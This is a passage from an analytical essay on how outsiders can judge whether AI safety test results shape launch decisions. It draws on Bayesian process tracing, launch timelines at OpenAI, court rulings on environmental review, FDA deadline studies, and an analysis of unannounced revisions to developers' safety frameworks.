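Bennett and colleagues ask the analyst to "mentally inhabit" the world each explanation describes and judge how surprising the evidence would be there. This is still a judgment, but analysts who avoid numbers have to make it too. Anyone who says the delay is strong evidence of influence is assuming that a delay would be much less likely if the tests had no influence. Writing this assumption down lets other people disagree with it.

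It also lets them check whether the disagreement matters. With the same evidence, someone who started at 10% would end at 18%, and someone who started at 60% would end at 75%. A more important assumption is that a launch has only a 10% chance of being delayed if the tests merely ratify a decision already made. If the company often misses its dates and the true chance is 30%, the likelihood ratio for the delay falls from 6 to 2. The final probability is then 22%, lower than the starting probability of 30%.

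So the conclusion depends on how often this company's releases slip for other reasons. An outsider may be able to find this out from earlier announcements, which would help more than arguing about whether the final answer should be 46% or 50%. I would not trust the calculation to support a claim that depends on that difference.

### Evidence that comes from the same source

Collier and Mahoney both point out that passing several weak tests can be strong evidence for an explanation, because a false one is unlikely to pass them all by luck. This is true only if the tests are reasonably independent.

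Suppose four news articles say the hacking result delayed the launch, and each article is twice as likely to appear if the result influenced the launch as if it only ratified it. If the reporters worked independently from different sources, the combined likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, which raises the probability of influence from 30% to 87%. If all four relied on the same company spokesperson, the last three articles add nothing, so the ratio stays at 2 and the probability rises only to 46%.

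The two pieces of evidence in the main calculation are not independent either. A company that delays a launch because of a bad result will probably use the time to improve its safeguards. To account for this in Bayes' rule, the analyst should use the probability that no safeguard changed, given both that the result influenced the launch and that the launch slipped. If that probability is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the two pieces of evidence cancel out exactly and the final probability is 30%.

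### When two explanations are both true

A launch decision either depended on the test result or did not, so the test cannot have both shaped the launch and only approved it afterwards. But a bad test result and a shortage of chips can both contribute to the same delay, so evidence for one does not rule out the other.

Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, argues that mutually exclusive explanations are very rare in social science, although existing guidance on process tracing explicitly covered only those. Some explanations are what Zaks calls congruent, meaning that they jointly produce the outcome. Zaks used these distinctions to reanalyse a well-known study of the Fashoda crisis, an 1898 confrontation between Britain and France, and found that the same evidence could lead to new and sometimes contradictory conclusions. In an addendum, Collier accepts that process tracing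 is much more useful when analysts consider this wider range of relationships.

Zaks also proposed new rules for calculating probabilities when two explanations can both be true. Bennett and colleagues replied that ordinary probability theory already covers such explanations, and that changing its rules leads to contradictions. One of the proposed rules, for the chance of finding a clue if two congruent explanations are both true, multiplies the chances of missing the clue under each.

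For example, suppose one explanation is "the result delayed the launch" and the other is "the result delayed the launch and led to a new filter". Under each, the analyst has a 50% chance of missing a particular memo. If both explanations are true, the rule multiplies these chances and gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. But the first explanation is true whenever the second is, so "both are true" means the same as "the second is true", which has a 50% chance of a missed memo. The rule is therefore inconsistent, because it gives both 25% and 50% for the same case.

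I find this reply convincing about the mathematics, but Zaks was right that analysts should not treat every pair of causes as competitors. Bennett and colleagues suggest rewording the explanations so that only one of them can be true. If the company had both a bad result and a shortage of chips on 1 June, and nothing else could have caused the delay, there are four possibilities:

- The result was enough to delay the launch, and the shortage was not.
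- The shortage was enough to delay the launch, and the result was not.
- Either would have been enough without the other.
- Neither was enough, but the two together were.

The delay depended on the test result if only the result was enough by itself to cause it, or if it took both the result and the shortage. If either was enough by itself, the shortage would have delayed the launch anyway, so on a strict reading the result had no influence.

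Suppose the chips arrive on 5 June and the company still waits for the testers to repeat the hacking test. This would be surprising if the delay had needed the shortage, so either the test result was the only cause sufficient to delay the launch, or the result and the shortage were each sufficient. In both cases, the company would have launched soon after 5 June if the result had been good. The later part of the delay therefore depended on the result, whatever caused the first few days.

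For the same reason, passing a doubly decisive test doesn't always rule out other explanations, although Collier's original account says that it confirms one explanation and eliminates all the others. A unique trace is one that no other explanation predicts, but another explanation can be compatible with a trace it doesn't predict. For example, two explanations would each pass a demanding test if a recording showed the leaders moving the date because of the hacking result and purchase orders showed that the company also had too few chips to launch.

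To rule out the shortage as a cause, the analyst needs evidence against it, such as figures showing that the company had plenty of spare computing power on 1 June. An outsider who can choose which launch to study might therefore prefer one where the company clearly had enough chips. That would make it easier to tell whether the test result mattered, but the launch could not show which cause has more influence when both are present.

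### Choosing the tests after seeing the evidence

Process tracing leaves analysts free to decide how much a piece of evidence matters after they have looked for it. An analyst can call a memo a smoking gun if it turns up, or decide that a memo was never very likely if it doesn't. The same analyst might have set a different test before starting to look.

Mahoney allows analysts to design a test after discovering a clue. Fairfield and Charman (2018), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research in Qualitative Social Science*, defend this practice against the charge that it counts evidence twice. Including the memo in both the background information and the evidence does not change the result, because "the memo exists and the memo exists" contains no more information than "the memo exists". The probability that the memo would exist under each explanation also does not depend on when the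 analyst read it.

A clue may also suggest an explanation that nobody had considered. The memo might mention, for example, that an insurer had threatened to withdraw its cover. Bennett and colleagues recommend first estimating how plausible the new explanation was from the information the analyst had before seeing any of the evidence, then assessing it against all the evidence, including the memo. They also advise starting with simple explanations and adding complicated ones only if the evidence suggests they would do significantly better.

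This answers the logical objection, but people find it hard to set aside what they know. An analyst who has read the memo may struggle to judge how likely it seemed beforehand, particularly if they already had a strong opinion of the company. Van Evera advises researchers to explain and defend their predictions, since many disputes are about what an explanation predicts. It is best to do this before the evidence arrives. In the example, a critic and a supporter of the company could each write down on 11 May how likely a delay would be if the leaders took the result seriously, and how likely if they did not. They might still disagree after the announcement on 12 May, but neither could easily revise their earlier estimates.

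## What can test dates and launch dates show?

An outsider can sometimes check from public documents whether a developer's leaders had a test result before they decided whether to launch. This check can rule out the possibility that the result influenced the decision but can't confirm that it did. It doesn't require guessing anyone's motives.

### The dates to collect

| Date | Where to look | What is usually missing |
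| --- | --- | --- |
| When the developer finished the version it tested | The system card or an outside tester's report | The exact date. Many reports mention only "an earlier checkpoint", meaning a version saved partway through training |
| When testing started and finished | Outside testers' reports and press accounts | Both dates, though a rough duration such as "a week" sometimes comes out |
| When the decision-makers received the result | Internal messages, minutes, staff accounts | Nearly always missing |
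| When they decided | The same places, and occasionally a public statement | Nearly always missing |
| When the company announced the launch | Its website and its leaders' social media posts | Seldom missing |
| When users got access | Release notes and news reports | Seldom missing, though different groups may get access on different days |
| When the company published its report | The system card and archived copies of it | The dates of later edits, unless the company logs them |

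The two dates that matter most are when a developer's leaders learned the test result and when they decided whether to launch, but developers almost never publish either. Outsiders can still use test and launch dates to narrow down when each happened. For example, METR received an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025, so its findings could not have influenced anything OpenAI decided before that final week.

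That limit applies only to METR's results. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes outside assessments as a way to "confirm or provide additional evidence" for claims about OpenAI's models. An outside tester brought in to confirm a conclusion can arrive weeks after the company's own staff have their results.

### What each order of events supports

A test result that arrives after a decision cannot have influenced it, but it can still influence later decisions about the launch. Suppose a company's leaders decide on 1 March to release a model on 1 April, and a bad result arrives on 20 March. The result cannot explain why they chose 1 April, but they could still respond to it by postponing the release, adding a filter or limiting who gets access.

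If a test result came before the launch, the dates show only that it could have influenced the decision, and most launches will pass that check. The time between the result and the launch is a little more informative. A developer that gets a bad result a month before launch can still build a new safeguard. If the result comes the evening before, the developer can only launch anyway, restrict access or postpone, and postponing may be embarrassing if it has already announced the date. A developer that regularly schedules its tests to end just before launch makes it harder for itself to act on the results.

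A test can also affect a decision before it produces a result. For example, a company might postpone a launch to run more tests.

### GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post reported in July that safety staff had felt pressure to rush the model's safety tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, according to three people familiar with the matter. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and one of the three complained that nobody yet knew whether the model was safe to release.

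A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, gave the paper a fuller timeline. In April, he realised that time would be tight and agreed a "fallback plan" with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results. The tests on the new version then took one week, which he called "squeezed" but sufficient.

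The leaders had chosen the launch date before the tests on the final version began, so those tests did not influence the choice of date. The party invitations add little evidence, because staff expected the model to pass. A company that was prepared to stop after a bad result might still book a party if it expected a good one.

The fallback plan is much better evidence, because OpenAI decided how it would respond to a bad result before anyone knew the result. If the account is accurate, a bad result would have changed which version the public received, but OpenAI would still have launched a model called GPT-4o, probably on the same day. The plan also relied on tests of the earlier version. Those results already existed, so they could have influenced the launch date, although the later ones could not.

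Nothing alarming turned up, so nobody found out whether OpenAI would have followed the plan. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features at first to continue its safety work. Holding back those features would have changed what OpenAI released, not the release date.

### When a commitment comes before the review

American courts have had to decide when an official review comes too late to matter. The regulations for the National Environmental Policy Act require a federal agency to prepare its environmental review early enough to contribute to the decision. The agency must not use the review for ratification, that is, "to rationalize or justify decisions already made".

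The Ninth Circuit's *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court decision, concerned the Makah, a tribe in Washington state that wanted to resume hunting gray whales after 70 years. The tribe needed a quota from the International Whaling Commission, and only the US government could propose one. The main events were:

- 22 March 1996: the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signs an agreement to propose a quota.
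- June 1997: a lawyer for opponents of the hunt complains that there has been no environmental review.
- 22 August 1997: NOAA publishes a draft review.
- 13 October 1997: NOAA and the tribe sign a second, similar agreement.
- 17 October 1997: NOAA issues the final review, which finds no significant impact.
- 18 October 1997: the Commission's annual meeting takes place.

The court ruled that the review came too late, because NOAA had reached the "point of commitment" when it signed the first agreement and began to act on it. NOAA could have made its promise conditional on the outcome of the review. Because it did not, a bad finding might have forced it to break a contract.

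The court also considered the government's withdrawal of its first proposal in June 1996. The government withdrew it, with the tribe's agreement, because it lacked the votes and not because it was reconsidering the environmental effects, so the withdrawal did not show that the government was still free to change its mind.

For an AI launch, this suggests looking for the date when it became hard to act on a bad result, which may come well before any formal decision. A contract to supply a customer with the model by 1 June commits a company to much more than a party invitation does, unless the contract lets the company withdraw if the model fails a safety test. Such a clause would be good evidence that the company had left itself able to act on a bad result.

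The agreements also show why it helps to ask about each part of a decision separately. The October agreement confined the hunt to open water, apparently to protect whales that spend the summer near the coast. The draft review had been public for seven weeks by then, so it could have influenced where the tribe would hunt, even though it came too late to influence whether the government supported the hunt. The court did not say that the review had affected the location.

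The ruling was narrow, because the judges accepted that an agency can have a preferred option, and even begin preliminary work on it, before completing a review. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld dissented. He thought NOAA had not yet committed itself when the majority said it had, because the tribe could not hunt until regulations were in place and NOAA could still change its mind before then. He also objected that the majority had shown only that the agency knew which answer it wanted, not that anything was wrong with the review itself.

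Kleinfeld warned that punishing agencies for recording their preferences would drive those preferences "into the land of winks and nods". The same could happen with AI companies. If critics treat every early launch party invitation as proof that the tests were a formality, companies will learn to send the invitations later, and outsiders will have one less date to use as evidence.

The Ninth Circuit ordered a new review and later found, in *Anderson v. Evans*, that the government's new review left substantial questions unanswered.

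### Shorter tests

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had greatly reduced the time it allowed for safety tests. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, a newer model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper based its report on accounts from eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) adds that testers found some of GPT-4's dangers only two months into testing. One current tester called the shorter schedule "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

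OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing intermediate versions of its models, and the company said these were nearly identical to the final ones.

METR also said it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" before the model's release, and it expected that more effort would have drawn better performance out of the model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*.

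A longer test can find more, but its length doesn't determine whether anyone would act on the findings. A one-week test that ends a month before launch leaves more time to respond than a six-month test that ends the night before. Testing an intermediate version can help because the results arrive earlier, but they may not apply to the released model.

Still, a very short test can hardly influence a launch if everyone knows the result in advance. If dangers like GPT-4's take two months to discover, a model will almost always pass a one-week test, so the leaders can plan on it passing.

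After the GPT-4o launch, Held said OpenAI had committed to giving the process more time in future. The Financial Times published its report nine months later, so either the company did not keep this commitment for o3 or it gave its own staff more time than it gave the people who spoke to the newspaper. Its practice has varied since then. In July 2025 it delayed a different model to run more safety tests, and in August 2026 it announced a worrying early finding about Astra almost four weeks before the public could use it.

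### What deadlines do to approvals

Research on medicines has examined whether deadlines affect the quality of approvals. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues compared drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later.

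The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter corrected them, said the FDA's own records also contained errors, and stood by the conclusion, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected figures, the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem.

One objection is that risky drugs may take about as long to review as the deadline allows, so drugs approved near the deadline would have more problems even if the deadline had no effect. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, used the fact that the FDA had no such deadlines before a 1992 law. They expected more approvals at the deadline than just before or after it, and more than at the same stage of review in the years before the law. They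 found that approvals did pile up before deadlines, and that these drugs later had more safety alerts, severe warnings or withdrawals.

Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggest a possible reason, which is that reviewers under time pressure may have neglected the final stage of their work, when they settle the label's warnings and the plans for managing risk. Similarly, a team testing an AI model might finish its tests but have no time to discuss which safeguards the results require. The Safety Advisory Group was at risk of this with GPT-4o.

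Most AI developers set their own launch dates, so a study of unofficial deadlines may be a closer comparison. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Drugs approved at these times had significantly more adverse effects, including deaths, and the pattern was strongest for drugs regulators had rushed most.

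An outsider could try the same comparison on AI launches by dividing models into two groups, those whose tests ended just before a planned launch date and those whose developers had time to spare. The outsider would then count later problems in each group, such as dangerous abilities that the tests missed or safeguards that the company had to repair within weeks. More problems in the first group would suggest that the launch date affected how carefully the company reviewed its test results.

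There are probably too few launches with known test dates to do this well. Even a clear difference would not show that the company ignored its tests, because a rushed reviewer might still stop the worst models. The drug studies have the same limitation, since they covered only drugs that regulators approved.

### A delay for testing or a delay because of a result

In summer 2025, OpenAI twice postponed the release of its first open-weight model in years. Anyone can download the weights of such a model and run it on their own computers, so the developer cannot take it back if it proves dangerous.

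Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the first delay of the company's open-weight model in June, citing "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). On 11 July, he announced a second delay because the company, which had planned to launch the model the following week, needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", as quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. He gave no new date. Aidan Clark, a head of research at OpenAI, said "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

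By OpenAI's account, the first delay had nothing to do with safety and the second was to allow more testing. The additional tests had not yet happened on 11 July, so their results cannot have caused the second delay. A worrying earlier result might have prompted the additional tests, but Altman did not mention one.

A delay for testing is still some evidence that the results matter. Waiting costs money, and a company that would launch regardless of the results would gain only a better reputation by waiting. But Feldman and March argued that looking careful can be reason enough for an organisation to collect information.

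OpenAI also asked METR to review its methods for testing whether a malicious user could retrain the model until it reached the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI had asked only for recommendations that its staff could carry out within 14 business days. So METR could still improve the tests, but a proposal that needed two months of work was out of scope, however important.

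OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. The dates do not show what OpenAI would have done if the retrained model had reached High, which matters much more than the delay for judging whether the results influenced the launch.

Competition could also explain the second delay. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* noted that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K2 model in the same week. OpenAI may have wanted time to improve its own model so that it would not compare badly. The June delay makes this a little more plausible, because it shows that this release could be delayed for reasons unrelated to safety.

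Knowing when OpenAI finished the version it released would help explain the delay. Competition becomes a more likely reason if engineers kept improving the model's general abilities after 11 July, while Altman's explanation becomes more likely if they only tested the unchanged model.

### How dates can mislead

OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it is "measuring and testing continuously." If testing never stops, some results will always come before a decision and others after it, so the company can claim it tested first while a critic claims it decided too soon. An outsider should instead pick one result, preferably one that surprised the testers, and check which decisions were still open on the day it arrived.

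A test result can delay a launch without changing the announced date if the developer has left spare time in the schedule. Suppose a developer could release a model on 1 May if all goes well, but announces 22 May to leave time for problems. After a bad test result, engineers spend three weeks on a new safeguard, and the model comes out on 22 May. The result delayed the release by three weeks, but outsiders see a launch that was on time.

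Developers seldom publish their target launch dates, so a company can say that it delayed a model for safety without saying when it would otherwise have launched. Altman's statement in July 2025 was more useful than most because it gave the week of the planned launch. Without a date like that, an outsider can look for evidence of the original plan, such as a customer contract or an event invitation. If there is none, the company deserves less credit for the delay, although the plan may simply have been informal.

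A report's publication date can also be misleading. OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card in August 2024, about three months after launching the model, and METR published its review of the open-weight tests in October 2025, eleven weeks after the open-weight release. Anyone who relied on those dates would wrongly conclude that the work came after the launch. Readers can just as easily make the opposite mistake with a system card published on launch day, by assuming that the leaders had seen every result in it when they decided to launch.

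## Do thresholds set in advance prove that results matter?

Dates can show that a company's leaders had a test result in time to use it. If the company also said beforehand which result would stop the launch, outsiders can check whether the leaders kept that promise. A threshold set in advance does not prove that results matter, because the company can later ignore, reinterpret or change it. The best evidence comes when a model crosses the threshold and the company has to choose between its promise and its launch plan.

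Setting the threshold early also stops people from choosing the standard after they see the results. Suppose a developer runs ten independent tests on a dangerous model, and each has a 20% chance of giving a falsely reassuring result. The chance that at least one is reassuring is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so a developer that decides afterwards which test matters most can usually find one that supports a launch. If it had named a single test in advance, the chance of false reassurance would be 20%.

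### Heart trials before and after registration

Medical researchers face the same temptation, because a trial usually measures many outcomes and a treatment may seem to improve one by luck. Preregistration is meant to prevent this by having researchers publicly record, before anyone knows the results, which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and blood vessel disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

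Registration may not have caused the fall. Every later trial registered and no earlier one did, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same pattern. The share of trials using placebos hardly changed, so Kaplan and Irvin found little support for the idea that later treatments showed a benefit less often because they were compared with effective drugs. But they accepted that ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. The institute had also become more involved in running the trials. They concluded that their study could not establish cause and effect.

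Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, almost half of the trials might have reported a success. This does not show that earlier researchers chose their outcomes this way.

Researchers who register a trial commit only to how they will judge the treatment. They do not have to promise that anyone will stop using it if it fails. A developer setting a threshold has to decide both how it will judge the model and what it will do next.

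### What a binding threshold needs

An outsider can hold a developer to a threshold only if it has five features:

- **A measurable trigger.** Two people with the same results should agree on whether the model crossed the threshold.
- **A fixed test.** The developer should settle the tasks, the tools and the number of attempts before testing starts.
- **A stated consequence.** The developer should say what it will do if the model crosses the threshold.
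- **A named decider.** Outsiders should know who has to act.
- **No quiet revision.** If the developer changes any of this, it should say so, preferably before it knows the result.

For example, a developer could announce that if a model completes more than 20 of 50 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, the chief executive will not release it until an outside team has spent two weeks trying and failing to get past the model's misuse filters. If the model completes 30 tasks and the developer releases it the next day, the developer has clearly broken its promise.

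The number of attempts a model is allowed can determine whether it crosses a threshold. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 for one of its models on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. Only the second score would have crossed a threshold of 0.5.

The threshold also has to be one the model might plausibly reach. If nobody expects the model to complete more than 10 of the 50 tasks, a promise to stop at 20 will not affect this launch, however precise it is.

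### How real frameworks compare

Few safety frameworks have all five features. In December 2025, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared, and conditions for halting development in eight. Most of the thresholds were written descriptions. Microsoft defended its own as more flexible while people are still learning how to assess the risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring companies that sign it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

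OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does well on two of the five: it specifies who decides, and it sets fairly clear consequences for models at the High and Critical levels. It does less well on the trigger. OpenAI sets score levels for its automated tests in advance, but the framework does not list them, and reviewers can overrule them.

One of the few numerical triggers in OpenAI's framework concerns AI that improves itself. A model reaches the Critical level if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, because the model will already have been speeding up research for months by the time anyone can measure it. The framework also lists an earlier sign, an AI agent with superhuman ability as a research scientist, but gives no number for it.

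Specific commitments can also disappear when a developer revises its framework. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of these documents and found several examples:

| Developer | Earlier commitment | Later commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | The same threshold without the example of doubling, and compared with "historical rates" |
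| Google DeepMind | Three named councils oversee decisions | An "appropriate governance function" oversees them |
| Meta | No outside release of a model at the high risk threshold | Release allowed with strong evidence that safeguards have reduced the risk |
| xAI | A model must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty | General criteria for whether a risk is acceptable |

The MASK threshold was unusually easy to check, but it applied to an alignment test, and a model could pass while being dishonest almost half the time. Meta's new rule may be sensible, since good safeguards can make a dangerous model safe enough to release. But it is easier to see whether a company released a model than whether its evidence was strong.

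### Clauses about rivals

Several developers also reserve the right to consider what their competitors do. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another company releases a model at High or Critical without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. Google DeepMind added a clause to version 3.0 of its framework that lets it consider how much a model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose.

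One reasonable argument for such clauses is that holding back a second model may protect the public very little if anyone can already get the same dangerous help from a competitor's model. But the clauses also make it harder to tell whether a test result influenced a launch, because a competitor's release can change the decision while the score stays the same.

OpenAI's clause is easier to check than a general right to consider competitors because it sets conditions. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards without announcing it, it would break its own rule. Still, OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met.

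### How often developers change commitments without saying so

A developer can avoid breaking a promise by changing it, and outsiders may not notice. In a study completed in September 2026, Zhu measured how often this happens. The study covers the frameworks of 12 developers, seven of which had published at least two versions. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, defined as statements that commit the developer to a practice, whether they say "must" or only "may".

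A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what would happen as a result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

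Some accounts mentioned a change only vaguely. For example, Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. In its list of changes, Microsoft mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" without saying that the discussions would become less frequent. Under Zhu's strict definition, a change described this vaguely counts as unannounced, while under the lenient definition, a change is unannounced only if the account doesn't mention it at all.

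Developers published accounts for eight of the 12 revisions, which contained 392 material changes. By the strict definition, 252 of these (64%) were unannounced. By the lenient definition, 118 (30%) were. The results for each revision were:

| Revision | Material changes | Existing commitments weakened, removed or moved | Unannounced (strict) | Unannounced (lenient) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
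| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 71% | 25% |

The other four revisions were xAI's, and xAI published no account of any of them.

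Across all 12 revisions, developers made 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another, but the share is still 70% without those changes.

Developers also left 70% of weakenings unannounced by the strict definition, compared with 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient definition, the figures were 33% and 30%. So developers were about as likely to mention a weakening as a strengthening, but their mentions of weakenings were more often vague.

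The commitments that matter most here are those about what a developer must do after a given test result. Of the changes to these commitments, 53% were unannounced by the strict definition and 28% by the lenient one. Both rates are a little below the overall ones, but an outsider who relies on a developer's own summaries will still miss many changes.

The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only person who classified the changes. Claude models classified them first, Zhu reviewed many of their decisions, and other runs of Claude models checked the results. Zhu had also written the rules and had a hypothesis about the answer. Because Anthropic makes Claude and two of the eight revisions in the table are Anthropic's, a check by other people or by another company's models would be particularly useful.

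The models' labels agreed well on which changes were material but less well on which ones the developer had announced. On a sample of 50 commitments, two models' agreement with Zhu on this second question fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The lenient rate depends much more on judgment than the strict rate does. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

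The rates also depend on the unit of counting. Counting sections instead of single commitments lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Zhu had no comparable figures for other industries, so it is unclear whether these rates are unusually high. The rates also don't show why developers left changes out. Someone writing a summary may describe the main themes and overlook details without meaning to hide anything.

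The table leaves out the revisions that Anthropic published with a redline, a marked-up copy showing every change to the text. Zhu traced one of these, from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline showed all five material changes, but by the strict definition Anthropic did not announce two of them in its written summaries. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

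Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, replaced version 2.2 on 24 February 2026. It was Anthropic's largest revision, and it had no redline marking the changes. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised since the policy's first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

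In version 2.2, which Zhu quotes, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model in training became as capable as one that required ASL-3 security. The pause would last until that security was in place and the company had established that it was sufficient. Version 3.0 dropped this promise, along with one to delete a model's weights in some circumstances.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. The old policy committed the company to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

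The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone. For example, if AI can dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that no users, even those backed by the most powerful states, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to work on security, log and monitor its AI development, test its safeguards and publish reports with outside review.

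Some promises depend on competitors. Anthropic has promised to delay development and release as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It can stop delaying when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new version in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

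If this is right, the old promise to pause was weaker evidence than many readers thought. But it also supports the critics' argument that a promise means little if the company can withdraw it once it becomes hard to keep. In the announcement that Zhu quotes, Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". A supporter could call this the honest time to change the rule, since it had not yet been broken. A critic could reply that Anthropic removed the promise just before it might have had to pause.

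Critics can also point to what the announcement left out. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about the revision and openly explained why it was loosening its promises to act alone, but Zhu found that 58 of the 86 material changes were unannounced by the strict definition and 27 by the lenient one. One of these changes removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Another removed the trigger for a full assessment. The old policy required an assessment when a model was four times ahead in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods, or after six months of improvements from techniques such as fine-tuning. The new policy requires a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic announced the new schedule but not that it had dropped the old trigger.

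Version 3.0 includes one threshold with a number, for AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. However, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic also revised this threshold, which covers automated AI research, in June and July 2026, according to a list of changes that Zhu reproduces from Anthropic's compliance documents. It acknowledged the change publicly in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which has a section on the updated threshold.

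Anthropic also keeps better records of some goals than of its older commitments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals that the company has completed or changed. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined, by 1 January 2027. It declared the goal complete in October. Outsiders can compare the result with the original goal, although Anthropic made the assessment itself.

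Press accounts suggest the policy still affects what the company does. In November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of it, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary in Swedish. At about the same time, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

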